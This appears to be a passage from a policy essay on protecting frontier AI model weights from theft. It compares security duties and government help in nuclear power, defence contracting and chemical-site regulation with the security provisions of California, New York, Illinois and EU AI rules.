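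A lab can allow for this uncertainty when it sets its budget. The invented lab in the earlier spending model would spend $391 million with no help, or $230 million if the state were certain to stop four out of five thieves before they reached the lab's own defences. Suppose instead that it must commit its money before it knows whether the help will arrive. If p is the probability that it does, the lab's best spending in millions of dollars is

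100 · ln(50 · (1 − 0.8p))

With a 50 percent chance of help, the lab should spend about $340 million. That saves it $51 million, less than a third of the $161 million it would save if the help were certain. With a 90 percent chance, it should spend about $264 million, but if the help then fails, its risk of theft is about 3.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

The calculation assumes that the lab can't catch up quickly after the help fails. This is realistic for buildings and chips, but less so for services like threat reports, which the lab could buy elsewhere within weeks. Labs can therefore rely on the government most safely for help they could replace quickly. For help that is harder to replace, like vetting against intelligence files, they need other safeguards to limit the damage if it stops, such as giving fewer people access to the weights.

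## How security duties are divided in other industries and in AI law

A lab that is unsure how much government help it will get would still benefit from knowing which attackers it has to stop by itself. American law has tried to define this for nuclear power plants since the 1960s. Private companies own most of the plants, a successful attack could harm far more people than just the owners, and no company's guards could hold off a foreign army.

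### Nuclear plants and enemies of the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, requires each operator to defend against a design basis threat, an attacker with specified abilities. *Purpose and scope*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes attackers who have military training, are willing to die, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may arrive in several groups by land or water, and may have an employee's help. The operator must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks. The exact weapons and numbers of attackers are in restricted documents.

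NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* limits this duty by exempting licence applicants from having to add design features or other measures specifically to stop such enemies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exemption in the new framework for advanced reactors, where an enemy can be "a foreign government or other person".

The exclusion came out of a dispute over two reactors that a power company applied to build in 1966, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to consider the possibility of an attack from Cuba at any time in the decades the reactors would run. The commission refused and wrote the exclusion into its rules in 1967. It argued that a civilian company could not predict an enemy's attack or design a defence against it, that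 the country had always left such defence to the military, and that much of the relevant information was secret.

In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule that applicants need not prove their plants safe from foreign enemies. The judges thought that requiring such proof would stifle the civilian nuclear industry, and that Congress expected an applicant to prove its plant secure only against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

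The NRC's current rules require much more than that, but the boundary between the operator's job and the government's is still vague. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that updated the requirements after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requires operators to defend against the strongest attacker that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. Industry groups wanted the national defence system to take responsibility for anything stronger. Other commenters asked for a clear boundary. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that it expected guards to keep fighting a stronger attacker even if they were less likely to win.

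It also defined the threat by what attackers can do, not by who sends them, so a group too strong for the guards is not automatically an enemy of the United States. This is sensible, because guards under fire have no time to find out who they are fighting.

Some critics suspected that the NRC had chosen a threat the companies could afford to defend against. The NRC denied this and said the law did not let it consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. It pointed instead to legal limits on private guards, who cannot have the military's most powerful weapons. Critics also wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC answered that, according to one official report, the attacks were four separate hijackings, although the FBI had treated them as a single act by four teams.

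The harder problem is that excusing a company from defending against a threat does not make the government defend against it. The NRC did not require operators to defend against aircraft because it thought better airport and airline security was the right answer. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that al Qaeda considered crashing a plane into a nuclear plant near New York and decided against it partly because it wrongly assumed that someone was protecting the airspace.

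Some commenters wanted federal guards at nuclear plants. The NRC said that it had no power to provide them and that using them would make two groups of employees with different bosses responsible for keeping the reactor safe during an attack. Government security staff inside an AI lab could cause similar conflicts.

### Who pays for nuclear security

The operators pay for their own guards and barriers, and their fees also cover most of the NRC's budget. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gives some idea of how the costs are divided. It proposes loosening many rules on physical security, cyber security and drug testing while keeping the design basis threat. The NRC estimates that, at a 7 percent discount rate, this would save the industry $557 million over 30 years and the NRC $3.4 million, so more than 99 percent of the savings would go to the companies.

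The NRC says plants would remain adequately protected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the rule's "clear objective" is to save the owners money. Lyman, of the same group, objects that the NRC would no longer count a deliberate meltdown as sabotage if the public's radiation dose stayed below a limit. The NRC says existing reactors would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent serious damage to the core.

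Nuclear rules also allow public protection to replace private protection. The Code of Federal Regulations lets some operators rely on police or other outside armed responders to stop attackers, up to the full design basis threat. According to Lyman, this means that owners of new reactors may not need their own armed force. But the operator has to give the responders information about the site, offer them regular training, and delay attackers until help arrives, so some of the money saved on guards has to go to walls and doors.

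### What mock attacks found

The NRC tests operators by staging attacks with mock weapons. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then running, and at 27 of them the attackers got far enough to have caused a meltdown. The owners had strengthened their security beforehand, so the 47 percent failure rate probably understates how weak the plants normally were. According to Lyman, the industry responded by pressing the NRC to end the tests. The NRC ended them that summer, then restarted them after staff complained to the press.

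Since 2005, Congress has required the tests at each plant at least once every three years. Results have improved greatly since then, with about 5 to 10 percent of plants failing each year. Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) reports that 18 of the 184 security inspections in 2023 were mock attacks. It is unclear how much of the improvement the tests caused, because the NRC also raised its requirements after 2001. But the tests did find weaknesses that owners had missed or accepted.

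In its main type of security test, the NRC has designed and run the mock attacks itself. On April 3, 2026, it voted to change this system. *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) reports that companies will lead their own drills from 2028. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the agency will still review and approve the scenarios, and that the revised inspections will need about half the resources.

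The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the new drills to professional wrestling. The comparison is harsh, because the NRC still has a say over the scenarios. But a company that runs its own test has an interest in passing it, and approving a written scenario does not ensure that the mock attackers try hard.

Cyber security is the part of nuclear protection most like the security problem AI labs face. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations to make cyber security inspections more effective, consistent and efficient.

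### Defence contractors and the F-35

Unlike nuclear operators, American defence contractors have no rule that excuses them from defending against foreign governments. The best-known theft from these contractors was of designs for the F-35 fighter. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, valued the aircraft's intellectual property at more than $50 billion. The government had strong reasons to protect the designs but failed to do so. Chinese hackers got into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others.

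In a separate case in 2016, a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from an Australian subcontractor. The data was sensitive but not classified, and Australia did not publicly name the hacker. The firm had about 50 employees, only one of whom looked after its computers, and some of its systems still used default passwords, so preventing the theft did not require secret intelligence.

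Long supply chains make such failures likely. If 200 firms hold useful designs and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one serious breach that year is about 87 percent. Labs have fewer suppliers with access to their weights, but they depend on cloud companies, data-centre owners and contractors.

The Pentagon now puts security standards into its contracts. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to meet 110 NIST requirements, such as controlling access and encrypting data. At first, contractors could attest to their own compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reports that auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that contractors had not consistently put the controls in place, and some lacked even a second login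 step.

The Pentagon therefore began to phase in a certification system in November 2025. Many contractors need an independent assessment to win contracts. A small group with the most sensitive work must meet 24 further requirements aimed at the most capable attackers, including states. Government assessors check whether they do, but contractors still have to build the defences themselves.

Contractors pay these costs first, but can often pass some of them on in the price of their government work. The Pentagon estimated that an independent assessment would cost a small firm roughly $100,000 every three years, on top of the cost of the security itself. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms see the rules as a serious barrier to defence work, and that some avoid it. A frontier lab could easily afford the assessment, but it would find it harder to pass on the cost of the security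 because most of its customers are outside government.

The NSA also gives defence contractors some services free. It blocks connections to websites known to be malicious, scans a company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses, and shares intelligence about hackers. Although these services are free, only roughly a thousand organisations had signed up by 2024, in an industry of more than 200,000 companies.

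The effect of the NSA's service on theft is hard to judge. The NSA has published counts of blocked connections, but one infected computer can account for thousands of them. No public study seems to have compared thefts at similar firms with and without the service. Small contractors probably gain the most, since they have few security staff. A frontier lab can already buy website blocking and scanning, so the NSA's intelligence would be more useful to it than those tools.

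Contract rules may also hold the government's access to a model to a high security standard while leaving the original weights on less secure systems. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can use models such as Claude through approved cloud services, but that the developer does not have to apply the same controls to its own development systems.

### Chemical sites after their rules lapsed

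The federal programme for chemical sites shows what security remains when the government stops doing its part. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, where terrorists might steal or release chemicals. From 2007, a site that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to meet 18 security standards. Each standard set a goal, such as preventing theft or controlling who comes in, and the site chose how to meet it. Federal inspectors reviewed the site's plan.

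The programme's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House of Representatives had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but an objection from one senator blocked quick approval in the Senate. CISA, which ran the programme, could no longer enforce the rules at about 3,200 sites. It also stopped its compulsory inspections, more than a third of which had found at least one security gap. RAND's study still listed the authority as expired in 2025, and Congress does not appear to have restored it since.

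CISA still offers advice and voluntary visits. When the law ended, companies still had the fences and cameras they had paid for, and many probably kept up their security. But they immediately lost CISA's check of employees and visitors against the government's terrorist watch list. The main chemical industry group asked Congress to bring the programme back, partly because its members had no way to do this check themselves.

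In January 2024, six months after the lapse, hackers got into the CISA system that held the sites' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but it warned companies that they might have. The law had required the sites to submit these files, and CISA still held them after the protection had ended. A lab that has to submit a security plan should ask where the agency will keep it and when the agency will delete it.

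### RAND's comparison of security rules

Mitch and colleagues compared these three sets of rules with others for electricity, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and government cloud services. They count seven regimes in all, although their list has eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some officials declined to take part during the change of administration.

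The study found four things that a working regime needs:

- **Authority and staff.** The electricity industry's own standards body could not make every utility comply until Congress gave it legal powers in 2005. The office that enforces health privacy lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches rose sharply.
- **Clear requirements.** Detailed rules are easier to check but can turn security into a form-filling exercise. Flexible goals suit unusual sites better, but judging whether a company has met them takes more skill.
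- **Independent checks.** Many health organisations that had assessed themselves lacked basic protections when auditors arrived. Some scanning tools for payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- **Consequences.** Regulators can fine a company, take away a licence or contract, or publish its failures. In practice they usually give it a deadline to fix the problem and save punishment for serious or repeated failures.

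These findings are useful but don't show which regime prevents the most thefts. Mitch and colleagues say they could not tell because too little data is public. They have better evidence on a narrower point, that companies often fail to do what they have promised when nobody checks.

For AI, the study compares four approaches:

| Approach | Who sets the rules | Expected security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
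|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | Government, under a new law | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Government, for companies that want its business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A group of AI companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Each company, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Mitch and colleagues do not pick a single best approach. They think compulsory standards may be right if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but lighter approaches make more sense if the danger is smaller. The partnerships in NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, most resemble voluntary cooperation, which Mitch and colleagues expect to achieve the least security.

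The compulsory version would involve the government heavily but leave the security work to the companies. A new law would give an institute in the Commerce Department power over developers of high-risk models. A lab that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have to write a plan to defend it against states. NSA or CISA specialists would then attack the lab's systems to test them, and the lab would have to fix the weaknesses they found. The worst violations might bring a fine of $10 million plus $5 million a day until the lab fixed the problem, perhaps capped at 2 percent of its yearly revenue.

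Even this plan aims only for roughly SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale. It does not say who would be responsible for stopping the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to withstand.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear operator would notice if its fuel disappeared, but an AI company can't detect the copying of a model's weights by checking whether anything is missing, because the original stays where it was. Nuclear fuel can also be hard to carry away and use, which is partly why the NRC relaxed some of the rules against theft for the experimental plutonium fuel it allowed at one plant. That fuel came in assemblies more than 12 feet long that weighed about 1,500 pounds each.

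This weakens the usual plan for guarding a site, which is to detect the attackers, delay them and wait for armed help. A limit on outbound transfers is a lab's closest equivalent to a physical barrier, since it can stretch the copying of a large model over weeks. The delay helps only if someone notices the copying. Police can surround a building when an alarm goes off, but usually only a lab's own engineers will be able to cut the connection in time.

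A nuclear plant can also sell electricity without connecting its safety systems to the internet, so the NRC can require isolated control systems without stopping the plant from making money. A lab, however, could not sell a popular model's answers from a completely isolated network.

The most important difference is how strongly foreign governments are deterred from attacking. A government that bombed an American reactor would risk war, and none has tried it. But governments often steal secrets from companies and rarely suffer much for it. If Congress copied the nuclear exclusion for AI, it would excuse the labs from defending against foreign governments, the attackers they most need to worry about.

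The original reasons for the exclusion also apply less well to AI. No lab can currently stop every operation by the strongest states, but the United States has no tradition of leaving defense against corporate espionage to the military, and foreign spies often use the same stolen passwords and unpatched software as criminals. Secrecy is also a smaller obstacle than it was in 1967. The NRC shares restricted details of its design basis threat with cleared people in the nuclear industry, and intelligence agencies could share threat details with the labs in the same way.

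For AI, defining a threat by the attacker's abilities, as the NRC does, would work better than copying the NRC's exclusion of attacks by enemies of the United States, because a lab often can't tell during a break-in whether the intruder is a spy or a criminal. A design basis threat for AI could describe an attacker with, for example, one recruited employee, one software flaw that nobody else knows about and a year to work. The lab would have to show that it could stop that attacker, whoever the attacker worked for. Government testers could play the attacker, as Nevo has proposed, and the agencies would have a clearer idea of which threats were left for them to handle.

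Such a definition would need frequent updates. The NRC took about 19 months after September 11 to issue its main order on the new threat, and almost four more years to finish the general rule. That pace is tolerable for a reactor that runs for decades, but in 2026 several AI developers matched a new level of hacking ability within about four months.

### What AI laws require

The main AI laws are much less specific than the nuclear rules about who must stop which attackers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois apply mainly to large developers of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply.

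| Law | Duty to protect weights | Attackers it names | How it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | Incident reports, usually within 15 days; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | No separate rule for states | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
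| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar framework | No separate rule for states | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Set a security goal and adopt measures that meet it | Outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects | Reports to the EU's AI Office; fines under the AI Act |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights and to follow that description, but it lets the developer decide how strong the security should be. Anthropic's stated aim of stopping criminals and corporate spies, but not the most capable states, could satisfy the law as long as the company did what it described. A developer would face more legal risk if it promised stronger security and failed to provide it than if it had promised little.

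The reporting rule in California's law has a large gap because it counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the company might never have to report the theft, even if it knew about it.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required reasonable protections against access that could lead to critical harm, including access by sophisticated actors. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, and the final version appears to have dropped the reference to sophisticated actors.

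Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits address a problem RAND found in other industries, where companies that checked themselves often fell short. But if auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework can still pass easily.

The EU code is more specific about theft. A company that signs it must name the attackers it intends to stop. It must also keep a register of the devices that hold its weights, encrypt the weights and limit access to them, or use equally effective measures. It has five days to report a serious breach in which someone takes the weights, even if no one has been hurt. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version leaves that out. The AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cyber security from every provider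 of a model the code covers, including those that have not signed it.

All these rules depend on deciding which models are dangerous enough to cover. California's rule uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as the RAND proposal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that such thresholds are attractive because a regulator can apply them before a model exists, when no one yet knows what it can do. Belfield concedes that large improvements in training methods would make this approach much less useful, since an equally dangerous model could then fall below the threshold.

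None of the four makes the government responsible for defending against state attackers. They contain no equivalent of the nuclear exclusion and do not promise a company help if a foreign intelligence service attacks it. Belfield suggests that companies report their protections to the government under rules that grow stricter over time, and that companies may need support from their governments' intelligence agencies at the highest levels of security. Even then, the company would have to ask for help and would remain responsible for the result.

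The American state laws therefore let a lab decide whether to plan for nation-state attackers. The EU code gives a lab less discretion, because the lab's security goal must cover every kind of attacker it expects. The NSA has said publicly that foreign intelligence services are targeting the labs, so an American company that has signed the code would struggle to argue that it does not expect them.
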